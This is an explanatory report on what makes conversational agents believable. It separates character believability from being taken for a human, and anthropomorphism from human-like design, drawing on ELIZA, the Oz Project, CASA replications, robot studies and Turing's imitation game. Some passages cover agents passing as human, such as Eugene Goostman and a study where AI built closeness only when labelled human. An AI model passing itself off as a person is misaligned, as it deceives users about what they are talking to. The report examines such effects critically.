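# Believability in conversational agents: how it differs from anthropomorphism and what leads users to judge an agent human

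## What does it mean to call a conversational agent believable?

A conversational agent is software that holds a conversation with a person in text or speech, with or without a visible body. Examples include customer-service chatbots, the voice assistants on phones and ChatGPT. Some agents are built for tasks such as booking a flight, and others mainly for chatting. *Cognitively Inspired Components for Social Conversational Agents* (Clay, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) sorts agents by how they produce a reply. Retrieval agents choose from answers people wrote beforehand, generative agents compose new ones, and a less common kind follows fixed rules.

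Researchers have asked for decades whether conversational agents are "believable". Some mean that the agent comes across as a living character, as a well-drawn cartoon animal does. Others mean that people take the agent for a human being. Neither group means that the agent is truthful or trustworthy. An agent can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so authors cause confusion when they apply a result obtained under one to the other. Among users of the first well-known chatbot, there were already both reactions, seeing the agent as a living character and taking it for a human.

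### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s and named it after the heroine of *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak like a lady. ELIZA was a general platform, but most people who remember it are thinking of DOCTOR, a script that made it respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, by turning the patient's statements back into questions. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), whose team found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021, document several other scripts, including one for mathematics tutoring and a parody of Richard Nixon.

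In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) said he wanted to take the magic out of the program by explaining it, so that readers would think they could have written it themselves. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords listed in a dictionary. Keywords are ranked, and a higher-ranking keyword replaces a lower-ranking one found earlier in the sentence. Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template has reassembly rules for building a reply from those parts.

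Weizenbaum's example for ELIZA is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) replaces the 3 with the third part, "hate", to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program doesn't use the meaning of "hate" and would treat "envy" the same way. When the same template matches again, the program uses the next reassembly rule on the list, which delays repetition. If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or a stored reply that it built from an earlier statement.

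ELIZA's conversations could read surprisingly well. In the one Weizenbaum published, the user complains that men are all alike, then mentions a boyfriend, a mother, and a father who is afraid of everybody, and the replies seem to follow the thread. But Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every reply except the last responds only to the sentence just before it, and that readers supply any other continuity themselves. The last reply returns to the boyfriend by using an earlier remark that the program had stored. The transcript seems to be genuine. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, ran the original code on an emulated IBM 7094, the machine it was written for, and on the project's web page, also titled *ELIZA Reanimated*, the team describes reproducing the published conversation almost exactly.

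Weizenbaum chose the therapist's role because it excuses ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption and then credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that the partner may not have. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that the setting made an "illusion of mutual understanding" easy to create, and he compared it with cocktail-party talk, in which people respond to remarks they have not fully understood.

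Before a first session with DOCTOR, he also told people to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of the role. When somebody did, the replies quickly got worse. So the early reports about ELIZA come from people who had agreed to play along.

One user was Weizenbaum's secretary, who had long watched him work on the program. As Weizenbaum told it in 1967, she knew she was talking to a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding, but she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. His 1976 book, quoted in *Weizenbaum's secretary* (McCarty, 2023), gives a stronger version, in which people quickly became emotionally involved with the program and "unequivocally" anthropomorphized it. Anthropomorphism is attributing human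 traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human.

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some users had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. He did not say how many users there were or what they had known beforehand, so this is an anecdote, like the story of the secretary. These users mistook ELIZA for a human, whereas the secretary wanted privacy with it even though she knew it was a program.

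Weizenbaum sketched a separate experiment for each case. In one, the experimenter would let people think that a person at another typewriter was writing the replies, then degrade the program step by step to find when they stopped believing this. In the other, people would know from the start that they were talking to a machine, and the experimenter would ask what the conversation led them to believe about it.

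### Believable as a character

This field took the word "believable" from the arts. The Oz Project, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that included Joseph Bates and Bryan Loyall, wanted to build interactive drama, in which a user moves among computer-controlled characters in a simulated world and a story takes shape. To learn what such characters needed, the group read work by people who made characters for a living, including Disney's animators, the cartoon director Chuck Jones and the playwriting teacher Lajos Egri.

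*An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) defines a believable character as one that seems alive, behaves in ways that make sense and "allows you to suspend disbelief". Mateas wrote as a member of the Oz group and was open about his bias. He distinguished believability from realism with the example of Bugs Bunny, who is believable even though nobody thinks he exists or that a real rabbit would behave like him.

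In this report, character believability means the degree to which an agent comes across as a living character whose behaviour makes sense, even to a user who knows it is artificial. It is a response in the audience, whereas human-likeness is a property of the agent, namely how closely its looks, language or behaviour resemble a person's. A character can be believable with rather little human-likeness. Mateas describes a demonstration in which a Sony robot dog lay down smoothly, put its head on its paws and got up again, and everyone in his group went "ahhhhh". He offers this only as informal evidence, and it bears on cuteness as much as on character, but the group cannot have been responding to a resemblance to a human.

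The Oz group turned its reading into a list of requirements. Loyall (1997), in *Believable Agents*, analyses them at length; Mateas gives the short form:

- Personality should show in everything the character does, including how it talks, moves and thinks, and it should be specific to that character.
- Emotion, to which Bates gave special weight, means that the character has emotions of its own and responds to other characters' emotions in its own way.
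- Self-motivation means that the character pursues its own aims whether or not anybody is interacting with it.
- Change should happen over time, in a manner that fits the personality.
- Social relationships should shape how the character treats others, and the interactions should alter the relationships in turn.
- The "illusion of life" collects what a human actor brings for free, such as pursuing several goals at once, reacting quickly, and being able to move, perceive, remember and use language.

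ELIZA does poorly on this list. DOCTOR has a manner, but it has no aims of its own and no preferred topics. Mateas criticizes chatbots in general, which he calls "chatterbots", for mostly reacting to each utterance and holding conversations that lack direction. He allows for partial exceptions such as Erin, a virtual bartender made by the company Extempo. Her emotional state shifted when customers argued with her, and she formed attitudes towards them.

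This definition also changes what counts as success. As Mateas saw it in 1999, artificial intelligence research measured competence by how many problems a program solved or how long a robot ran before it got stuck. A believable agent succeeds if the audience finds it believable, and it can be stupid, clumsy or badly adapted to its surroundings as long as it is so in its own style. Better answers therefore don't necessarily make a better character, and they might make a worse one if the character is supposed to be a fool.

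The Oz group worked largely with animated figures and story worlds, but their idea of believability also applies to agents that mainly talk. *Believable robot characters* (2011), for instance, applies it to three robot receptionists working in public. The paper argues that the key to a believable robot is a consistent storyline that fits what the robot says, how it moves and the culture around it. A visitor who asks a robot receptionist for directions can see that it is a robot.

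### Believable as a human being

Clay and colleagues use the word differently. For them, believability is largely a matter of whether users believe they are interacting with a human rather than a program. They trace the idea to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator has to tell a hidden machine from a hidden human. Researchers who build computer-controlled players for video games often use the word the same way, calling a bot believable when other players think a person is controlling it.

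This second quality, identity believability, is the degree to which a user believes, or cannot rule out, that the agent is a human being. The definition includes users who are unsure because an agent must already be fairly convincing to leave them in doubt. A user can also mistake an agent for a human without finding it interesting, likeable or vivid.

Mateas rejected this second aim. Many chatbots of his day were entries for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on a restricted Turing test, and he observed that their makers were trying to briefly fool people into thinking they were talking to "some generic person". A believable agent in the Oz sense has to be a particular character. He added that people watching a play or film stay engaged even though they know the characters are not real.

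An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A maritime museum lends visitors a tablet on which they can chat with Orla, a ship's cook in 1890. A line at the top of the screen states that Orla is a computer program. When a visitor asks about the captain, Orla replies that she has oversalted his porridge every morning for eleven years and that he has never once complained, which she takes personally. The visitor asks whether a person is typing this. Orla answers, "No, love, I'm a program on that tablet you're holding. Now, do you want to hear about the porridge or not?" and the visitor says yes.

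Orla has a grudge, a way of talking and something she would rather get back to, and the visitor happily goes along with it. Her character believability is high, but her identity believability is nil because the visitor has read the notice and had it confirmed. Conversely, a customer who sees "one sec" in a support window and, a minute later, "ok, refunded" may be quite sure that a person was typing but have no impression of a character.

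Clay and colleagues define believability by whether users think they are talking to a human. When they discuss how to achieve it, they cite Cybercafe, a system by Rousseau and Hayes-Roth in which people found consistent characters believable. Cybercafe came out of Stanford's Virtual Theater Project, where, according to Mateas, the designers specified characters by explicit dimensions of personality. People can find such a character convincing without mistaking it for a person, so the finding is about character believability. Showing that consistency also makes users think an agent is human would require separate evidence.

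### Belief in a mind, and four responses to a robot

Lester and Stone, who worked on animated tutors for teaching software, proposed a well-known definition in 1997 that falls between the two. They defined believability as the extent to which users "come to believe that they are observing a sentient being" with beliefs, desires and a personality of its own. This is stricter than the Oz definition, because the audience of a Bugs Bunny cartoon suspends disbelief without coming to believe that the rabbit is sentient. But it is looser than identity believability, since a sentient being need not be human. A program that a user took for an intelligent alien, or simply for a program with feelings, would meet it. Their definition is close to mind attribution, a user's judgment that an agent has thoughts, feelings or experiences.

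Rose, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2008), in *Empirical Investigations into the Believability of Robot Affect*, credit the definition with locating believability in the user instead of in the agent. But they argue that it is too strong, since people can find behaviour believable without ascribing beliefs or desires to whatever produced it, and too narrow, since researchers also use the word for several other things. They propose dropping "believability" as a scientific term and studying four separate attitudes that a person can take towards a robot's display of emotion.

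Receptivity is the weakest sense of believability, in which a person tacitly accepts that the robot could produce emotional behaviour. For example, someone who hears a cry for help, walks into the room and finds a robot and a coffee mug will wonder whether the robot, rather than the mug, cried out.

A pre-cognitive response is an involuntary reaction of the kind the person would have to another living being, such as a jolt of alarm at the cry. Recognition means that the person identifies what the display expresses, for example by thinking that the robot seems worried. The engineer who spent months programming the cry may recognise it and feel nothing. The last attitude, a disposition to ascribe an underlying emotion, is closest to Lester and Stone's account, because the person is prepared to believe that the robot really has the emotion it displays.

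Each attitude needs its own kind of evidence. Objective measures, such as physiological arousal or a change in task performance, provide evidence about the pre-cognitive response, while questionnaires before and after the interaction provide evidence about ascription. Rose and colleagues infer receptivity and recognition from the logical relations among the four attitudes. They assume that anyone who ascribes a real emotion to the robot must also be receptive, react involuntarily and recognise the display.

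They tested this on 50 engineering undergraduates at the University of Notre Dame. Each student worked with a robot on a pretend space mission, directing it by speech around a room to find a spot with a signal strong enough to send data home. After one minute, and again after two, the robot announced that its batteries were running low. Its voice stayed neutral for some students and grew more and more fearful for others. Some students shared the room with the robot, while the rest worked from another room with live video and sound.

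Among students in the same room as the robot, those who heard the fearful voice finished in 123 seconds on average, and those who heard the neutral voice in 156. The voice made no difference among the remote students (151 seconds with the fearful voice, 150 with the neutral one). Yet in both groups, students who had heard the fearful voice afterwards rated the robot as more stressed. Rose and colleagues concluded that the remote students had recognised the stress without believing in it. A questionnaire alone would not have distinguished them from the students who hurried.

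That conclusion goes beyond the data. The interaction between voice and location, on which the argument depends, was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A student could also feel sudden alarm without working any faster, so an unchanged finishing time is weak evidence that no involuntary reaction occurred. The claim that nobody can ascribe an emotion without first reacting to it is an assumption of the framework, which Rose and colleagues themselves want explored further.

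The experiment supports fairly well the more modest claim that setting affects how people behave towards a robot. The robot, its program and its voice were the same in both rooms, but people's behaviour still seems to have depended on which room they were in. This is why Rose and colleagues treat believability as a relation between an agent, a person and a setting. All the students also knew that their partner was a robot. Someone who knows this can still hold any of the four attitudes, so a high score on one of them is not evidence of identity believability.

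## How does believability differ from anthropomorphism?

Students in the Notre Dame experiment anthropomorphised a robot when they attributed stress to it, even though they knew it was a robot. People often treat believable agents the same way, so anthropomorphism and believability tend to occur together. Whether one requires the other depends on why people anthropomorphise and on which kind of believability is meant.

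### Why people anthropomorphise

People anthropomorphize inconsistently. Someone may plead with a car on a cold morning and think of it as just a machine by lunchtime. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory to explain this variation with three factors, one related to knowledge and two to motives.

People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to reason about other things. They anthropomorphise more when the knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to fit what they are reasoning about. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, an article about Epley's research, describes this process as automatic and identifies eyes or a voice as possible triggers.

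Effectance is psychologists' term for the desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings. The book chapter *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* explains that this means controlling, predicting and understanding them. A user who cannot work out why a chatbot keeps refusing a request may decide that it is being stubborn. This explains the software's behavior poorly, but it gives the user some idea of what to expect next.

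The other motive, sociality, is the need for company. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a paper on giving chatbots personalities, summarises the idea that when other people are absent, objects and even natural phenomena can stand in for them. The theory therefore predicts that people who lack social connection will anthropomorphise more.

Both motives belong to the user, not the agent. A lonely person might attribute feelings to a program that nobody else finds convincing as a character, let alone as a human. So strong anthropomorphism among a group of users is weak evidence that the agent is well designed.

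### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers even when they know what computers are. Researchers call this the "computers are social actors" paradigm, or CASA. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists some of the results: users returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it when it gave gender cues, and favoured a computer that belonged to their own team. They did so while explicitly denying that a computer warranted social treatment.

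People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating, and the founding experiment, published in 1994, tested whether they do the same for a computer. Heyselaar (2023), who repeated the experiment, describes the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. Students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told every student that 8 answers were right and praised its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on that same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

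The experimenters had removed almost everything that might prompt a social response. The computer had no face or voice, and it never referred to itself as "I". Even so, students who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who answered next door. The first group's answers also varied less, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies.

Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar ran the same procedure in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups averaged 5.7. The earlier difference in how much the answers varied also disappeared.

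Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. On this view, people will also stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors once they are used to them. The experiment did not test this directly, because it compared two rooms rather than a familiar technology with an unfamiliar one. An effect that large in a sample of 20 may also have been an overestimate. Heyselaar concedes that people today may assume that all computers are connected, in which case the students next door could have been polite as well. With 132 people, the experiment could also have missed a small politeness effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

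Other attempts have given mixed results. *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a later politeness study by Nass and colleagues, made by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020 with robots. Their data did not support the hypotheses. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* reports a near-replication of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human voice. That voice still increased social presence, the feeling of being with somebody, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

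*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies to compare how people treat an artificial agent with how they treat a human who performs equally well, in one-to-one interactions. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, counting 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

People took about the same risks in trusting an agent as in trusting a human (a difference of 0.02), told it about as much about themselves (0.03), and adapted to it about as much (under 0.01). But they behaved less generously or helpfully towards the agent (0.65), felt less bound by moral standards (0.38), and credited it with much less capacity for intentional action (0.71).

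This fits a modest version of CASA. People apply many, but not all, of their social habits to machines, and they can do so while attributing rather little mind to them. The gap in attributed mind is also less certain than the average suggests, because results varied widely across studies. In the studies where people communicated through a computer, as chatbot users do, the gap was smaller (0.37) and not statistically significant.

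### Mindless and mindful anthropomorphism

Nass and his colleagues called their participants' behaviour "mindless", meaning that social cues set off a habit before the person had thought about whether it applied. They did not call it anthropomorphism because they reserved that word for a sincere, considered belief that an object has human characteristics, and their participants held no such belief.

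Kim and Sundar objected in 2012 that anthropomorphism can be mindless. They distinguished mindful anthropomorphism, the deliberate judgment that a thing is humanlike, from mindless anthropomorphism, a spontaneous response to it as if it were a person. Lombard and Xu's revision of CASA likewise proposes combining mindlessness and anthropomorphism into a single account of why people respond socially to machines. Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism can increase together, as they did in Araujo's experiment with a chatbot that had a human name and human wording.

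Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism are harder to tell apart in practice. Kim and Sundar measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking people whether a website seemed humanlike or machinelike, natural or unnatural, lifelike or artificial. They measured mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "friendly", "sociable" and "personal" described it. The idea is that people who would never call a website humanlike may still call it friendly. But a user who calls a chatbot friendly might only mean that it writes in a friendly style. Asking people to stop and give a rating is also an odd way to measure an unthinking response. Behaviour seems a better guide, such as whether people rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating.

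### Does believability require anthropomorphism?

Clay and colleagues suggest that anthropomorphising an agent is necessary but not sufficient for users to find it believable. They say only that this "may hold", and they are referring to identity believability.

People can anthropomorphise something without taking it for human. Clay and colleagues mention military bomb-disposal robots, which look nothing like people and which a human operator steers remotely. Their teammates still regard them as individuals and sometimes read a malfunction as an attempt to communicate. Users of companion software are another example. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot. Participants liked humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance, but also constant availability and endless tolerance, which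 they could hardly expect of a person.

The other half of the claim is true of identity believability almost by definition. Anyone who believes that an agent is a human being will credit it with human traits, because that is how people think about human beings. (The qualification "almost" is for users who are merely unsure. Someone who thinks that a support agent could be a person or could be a script may not have credited it with anything yet.)

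It is misleading, though, to say that a user who mistakes an agent for a human is anthropomorphising a machine. The user's only mistake is about what they are talking to, and if it were human, it would be sensible to suppose that it had feelings. A user who learns the truth loses the reason for attributing feelings to the agent and may stop doing so at once, whereas somebody who pleads with a car knows all along that it is a machine. This distinction also matters for the imitation game, which the philosopher Diane Proudfoot has defended as a guard against anthropomorphism.

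The claim fails for character believability. People can find a simulated dog such as PETEEI convincing as a dog because it behaves like one. The Cambridge researchers Axelsson and Shevlin point to a separate word, zoomorphism, for animal-like qualities in machines.

Real dogs feel fear, so a person who sees fear in a simulated dog is treating it as a dog. One could object that a convincing dog has to seem happy or frightened, and that people anthropomorphise by attributing exactly such feelings, but this rules out the dog as a counterexample only if every feeling counts as a human trait. The claim can also fail because the visitor who enjoys hearing about Orla's grudge against the captain may be going along with a fiction, without believing that the program resents anybody.

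### A believable exercise partner

In a Swiss experiment, people found an agent believable without taking it for human. Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026), in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, recruited 280 people from the University of Lausanne's pool of student volunteers and gave each a goal of walking 10,000 steps a day. Some exercised alone, and some with another participant whom they could message in an app. The rest had a partner called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alex appeared to one group as a cyborg and to another as a human figure in a hoodie with an AI logo. The partners were available for three months, and the researchers kept counting steps for three more.

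Alex answered messages and sent one itself at 1 p.m. if nobody had been in touch for a day. It also reported its own made-up step counts, which the language model generated hourly and which were meant to challenge the user without being discouraging. The researchers told participants from the start that Alex was an AI, and Alex said so too.

Silacci and colleagues interviewed 30 participants afterwards and concluded that people rarely confused Alex with a human but readily accepted it as a believable AI partner. Its believability depended on whether its tone and behaviour suited that role. Interviewees noticed but tolerated its repetitive messages and excessive exclamation marks. They were less forgiving when Alex insisted on a walk they had no time for or sent reminders during a stressful week. Some used Alex's invented step count as a target, while one said that "deep down there's nothing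 behind it" and found it strange to compete with something that does not walk.

This is character believability as the Oz group understood it, even though the character is openly an AI. However, the evidence is qualitative. Some of the 30 participants had been paired with a human, so fewer than 30 could comment on Alex, and the researchers never asked the whole sample to rate believability. The study also cannot show whether Alex could have passed for a person, because the participants who talked to Alex knew it was an AI.

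The questionnaires do provide evidence about anthropomorphism. One scale measured participants' bond with their partner, using items such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me", and anyone who agrees with that item credits the program with an attitude. Participants who knew that their partner, Alex, was a program reported a stronger bond than those paired with a human, averaging between about 4.0 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 2.5 to 2.7. The human partners may explain much of this difference, since some replied curtly or never wrote at all.

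The order was reversed on social presence, where human partners scored about a point higher. This result is less certain because the paper gives two p-values for it, .059 in the text and .018 in the results table. Pairs of humans walked more than people with the cyborg version of Alex, but no group walked significantly more than those who exercised alone. Only 128 participants supplied step counts for the full six months, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

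The table sets this case beside four others.

| Case | Anthropomorphism | Character believability | Identity believability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates who read a bomb-disposal robot's errors as messages | Yes | Not assessed | No |
| Students who were polite to a tutoring computer in 1994 | Mindless at most | Not assessed | No |
| People who found the simulated dog PETEEI convincing | Not required | Yes | No |
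| People who exercised with Alex | Yes, for some | Yes | Rarely, if ever |
| Users who would not accept that ELIZA was a program | Only as a result of the mistake | Not recorded | Yes |

### What designers build and what users perceive

*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) distinguishes between building human-like features into a machine and perceiving human-like qualities in it. The first is anthropomimesis, which produces human-likeness, and the second is anthropomorphism. Giving Alex a hoodie was anthropomimesis, and the designers decided to do it. They did not decide whether a participant felt that Alex cared, which is a matter of anthropomorphism.

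The features may concern appearance, such as a nose or eyelashes, or behaviour, such as following social norms when talking. They may also mimic how the body works, as joints and muscle-like actuators do in some robots. Shevlin had earlier distinguished weak from robust anthropomimesis in software without a body. ELIZA is a weak case because it resembles people only superficially, while ChatGPT is a robust one because its behaviour is much closer to human patterns.

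Axelsson and Shevlin expect that human-like features will usually make people anthropomorphise more, but not always. Too many of them on an obviously artificial machine can seem fake. People also anthropomorphise things that nobody designed to look human, such as the bomb-disposal robots. In the Lausanne experiment, the two versions of Alex differed in how human the avatar looked, yet users reported much the same bond with both. Interviewees found the human figure more familiar, and some said it looked like them, but they also said that its appearance became less noticeable and that the way Alex wrote mattered more.

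The distinction also affects how much responsibility a designer bears when a user comes to harm through treating a robot as a person. Axelsson and Shevlin would assign the designer more responsibility when the design strongly encouraged this treatment, and less when the response was particular to that user. They make an exception for children and people with cognitive impairments, because designers should foresee their vulnerability.

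Their paper is short and purely conceptual, but it identifies real confusion over what "anthropomorphism" means. It cites a review of 57 robot studies that found seven definitions of the term, though the most common practice was to give no definition. Some of the studies used the word to mean the robot's shape. A researcher who writes that "anthropomorphism increased believability" could then mean that a more human-looking agent did better, or that users who attributed more human traits to the same agent also found it more believable. Those findings would require different experiments and imply different advice for designers.

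### Believability as a perceived mind

*Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026) starts from the complaint that language models are highly capable yet feel flat in a long one-to-one conversation. It defines believability as the degree to which a user attributes an inner life to the agent. This is the same as mind attribution, so the definition removes the distinction between believability and anthropomorphism. Lester and Stone's 1997 definition was already close to this one.

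According to Cochinescu, people infer a mind from four stances, each of which an engineer could build:

- Time means that the agent has a rhythm of its own and seems to go on existing between conversations.
- Truth means that it admits doubt and corrects itself, which is different from being accurate.
- Entropy means that it varies what it says while keeping a recognisable voice.
- Love means partiality towards one particular user.

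Users would notice these four stances partly through the agent's initiative, such as writing first, and partly through the timing of its messages. To distinguish the stances from intelligence, Cochinescu requires that agents built on the same underlying model be able to display more or less of each one. The proposed experiments would compare such agents and record how well they perform their tasks, so that greater intelligence could not explain the difference. If the four stances form a whole, an agent with all of them should seem to have more of a mind than the sum of their separate effects would predict.

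These are only predictions so far. Cochinescu acknowledges that the paper has no user data, and a prototype exists only for the time stance. Cochinescu also runs a companion app in which the agent sometimes writes first, and so has a commercial interest in whether the predictions hold. The paper cites an earlier study of embodied characters in a virtual world, in which acting on their own initiative did not make the characters more believable. Cochinescu hopes that private text conversations will turn out differently.

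Cochinescu's definition excludes cases that the Oz group would have wanted to include. A visitor who delights in Orla but regards her as a well-written program attributes no inner life to her, so Orla is not believable by that definition. It seems better to call what it describes "mind attribution" and to leave open how often this accompanies a believable character.

The most useful part of the proposal is a test of whether an effect survives disclosure. Suppose an agent that writes first seems to have more of a mind than one that only answers. The experimenter would explain to half the users of each version how the effect is produced. If the advantage disappears among the users who heard the explanation, it depended on concealment, and Cochinescu would abandon the design. The rule is deliberately strict, and Cochinescu accepts that it will reject some harmless designs, because an explanation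 can also spoil an effect the way seeing the wires spoils a puppet show.

Identity believability cannot pass this test if the explanation includes the fact that the agent is a program, since a user who accepts that fact no longer believes that the agent is human. Character believability can pass, and Alex's did, at least among the people interviewed. Other responses may or may not pass. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI was better than humans at creating closeness in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. This is not quite Cochinescu's test, because feeling close to an agent is different from attributing a mind to it, and the label identified the writer without explaining how the effect works. Still, the test is meant to catch effects like this one,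 which depend on a false label.

### What the questionnaires measure

The Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, is among the most widely used instruments in research on robots, and researchers have also used it for conversational agents. It has separate scales for anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. None measures believability, in either sense. A user may find an agent likeable, intelligent and safe but dull as a character, and never doubt that it is a program.

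Even the anthropomorphism scale is hard to interpret. Its makers define anthropomorphism as attributing human form, characteristics or behaviour to nonhuman things, which covers both a robot's face and its supposed feelings. Axelsson and Shevlin object that the scale does not clearly separate what the designer built from what the user perceived. The scale also suits only users who know they are dealing with a machine. Someone who believed the agent was a person would be puzzled to be asked how humanlike it was, and might well guess from the question that it was a machine.

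In 2023, Guo, Adamo and Mousas set out to measure believability itself with a scale for virtual agents. Cochinescu, who describes such scales as multidimensional, plans to draw on it in the planned experiments, along with questions about how much mind people perceive. Combining the two measures makes sense if believability is the perception of a mind. If believability and mind perception are different things, the scores would need to be reported separately, because a combined score would hide the users who enjoy a character but attribute no mind to it.

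To measure identity believability, researchers have to ask users directly whether their partner was a human or a machine. Offering only those two answers hides which users are unsure, so Schuetzler and colleagues (2020) offered six, from "definitely computer" to "definitely human". Any version of the question can make an unsuspecting user suspicious, so researchers must either ask it after the conversation or accept that it will change the rest of the conversation.

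Schuetzler and colleagues called what they measured mindful anthropomorphism, the name Kim and Sundar had given to ratings of how humanlike a website seemed. But one person can give opposite answers to the two measures. A visitor to the maritime museum might well place Orla near the "humanlike" end of Kim and Sundar's scale and then, having read the notice at the top of the screen, answer "definitely computer" to Schuetzler and colleagues' question.

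## What does the imitation game test, and how does it deal with anthropomorphism?

Schuetzler and colleagues asked people whether their chat partner was a computer or a human. Alan Turing built a game around that question in 1950. In his version, the judge talks to two hidden partners, one human and one computer, and has to say which is which.

### The rules

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, introduced the game with three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex. The interrogator sits in a separate room, communicates with the other two only in writing, and knows them as X and Y. The game then runs as follows:

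1. The interrogator puts questions to X and Y. In Turing's first example, X has to say how long his or her hair is.
2. The man tries to make the interrogator decide wrongly, so he may lie. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but so can he.
3. The interrogator ends the game by saying which player is the man and which is the woman. Calling them both women is against the rules.
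4. A computer now takes the man's part and, on the usual reading, a human of either sex takes the woman's. The interrogator has to tell the computer from the human and may raise almost any subject.
5. The computer does well if interrogators go wrong as often in this game as they do in the game with the man and the woman.

Turing did not specify how long a game should last or how many games to play, and people still disagree about the pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading treated this prediction as the pass mark and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling 33% of the judges. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's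 *The Turing Test* points out, Turing was forecasting how far computers would have advanced by the end of the century. His test could be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong.

The game with the man and the woman sets a different pass mark. By Turing's comparison, a computer passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran the man-woman game 37 times at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, without a time limit, and interrogators identified the man in 16 games (43%). They identified GPT-4-Turbo, the program in this experiment, 97% of the time. Since 43% was not significantly different from 50%, Temtsin and colleagues suggested that later studies could skip the man-woman game and use chance as the pass mark.

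Turing's comparison with a man can give a different result from a comparison with chance. If interrogators identified the man in 70% of games and the computer in 70%, the computer would pass Turing's comparison but fall short of chance, because it fooled them in only 30% of games. Chance seems the better standard for studying whether people take an agent for a human, because it doesn't depend on how well men imitate women.

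Turing described an earlier, chess-only version in a 1948 report. A rather poor player, C, plays against either another poor player, A, or a "paper machine", a person following a program's rules with pencil and paper. The moves pass between two rooms, and C tries to tell which opponent is making them. Turing thought that C might find this quite difficult, and he had tried a less tidy version himself. In Turing's wording, C plays only one of the two opponents, so the 1948 version lacks the side-by-side comparison of the 1950 game, although Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes C as playing both.

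The last version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing replaced the interrogator with a jury whose members should not be experts on machines. The jury judges many times, sometimes with a real man in place of the machine, and the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

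The jurors question one hidden partner at a time and say whether it is a human or a machine, which makes this a two-party test. Turing worried that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without properly considering the evidence.

### From thinking to believability

Clay and colleagues understandably trace believability back to this game. The machine has to make the interrogator believe that it is the human, which is nearly the definition of identity believability.

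Turing, however, introduced the game to address the question that opens his paper, "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. So he asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in the game, and he described doing well as a criterion for thinking. Clay and colleagues use the game but draw no conclusion about thinking. That is legitimate, because an experimenter can find out whether people take a program for a human without deciding whether it thinks.

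The game still differs from everyday identity believability. An interrogator knows that one of the two partners is a machine and is trying to identify it, whereas a customer in a support chat usually just wants help with a problem, so a program that interrogators always catch might still fool most customers.

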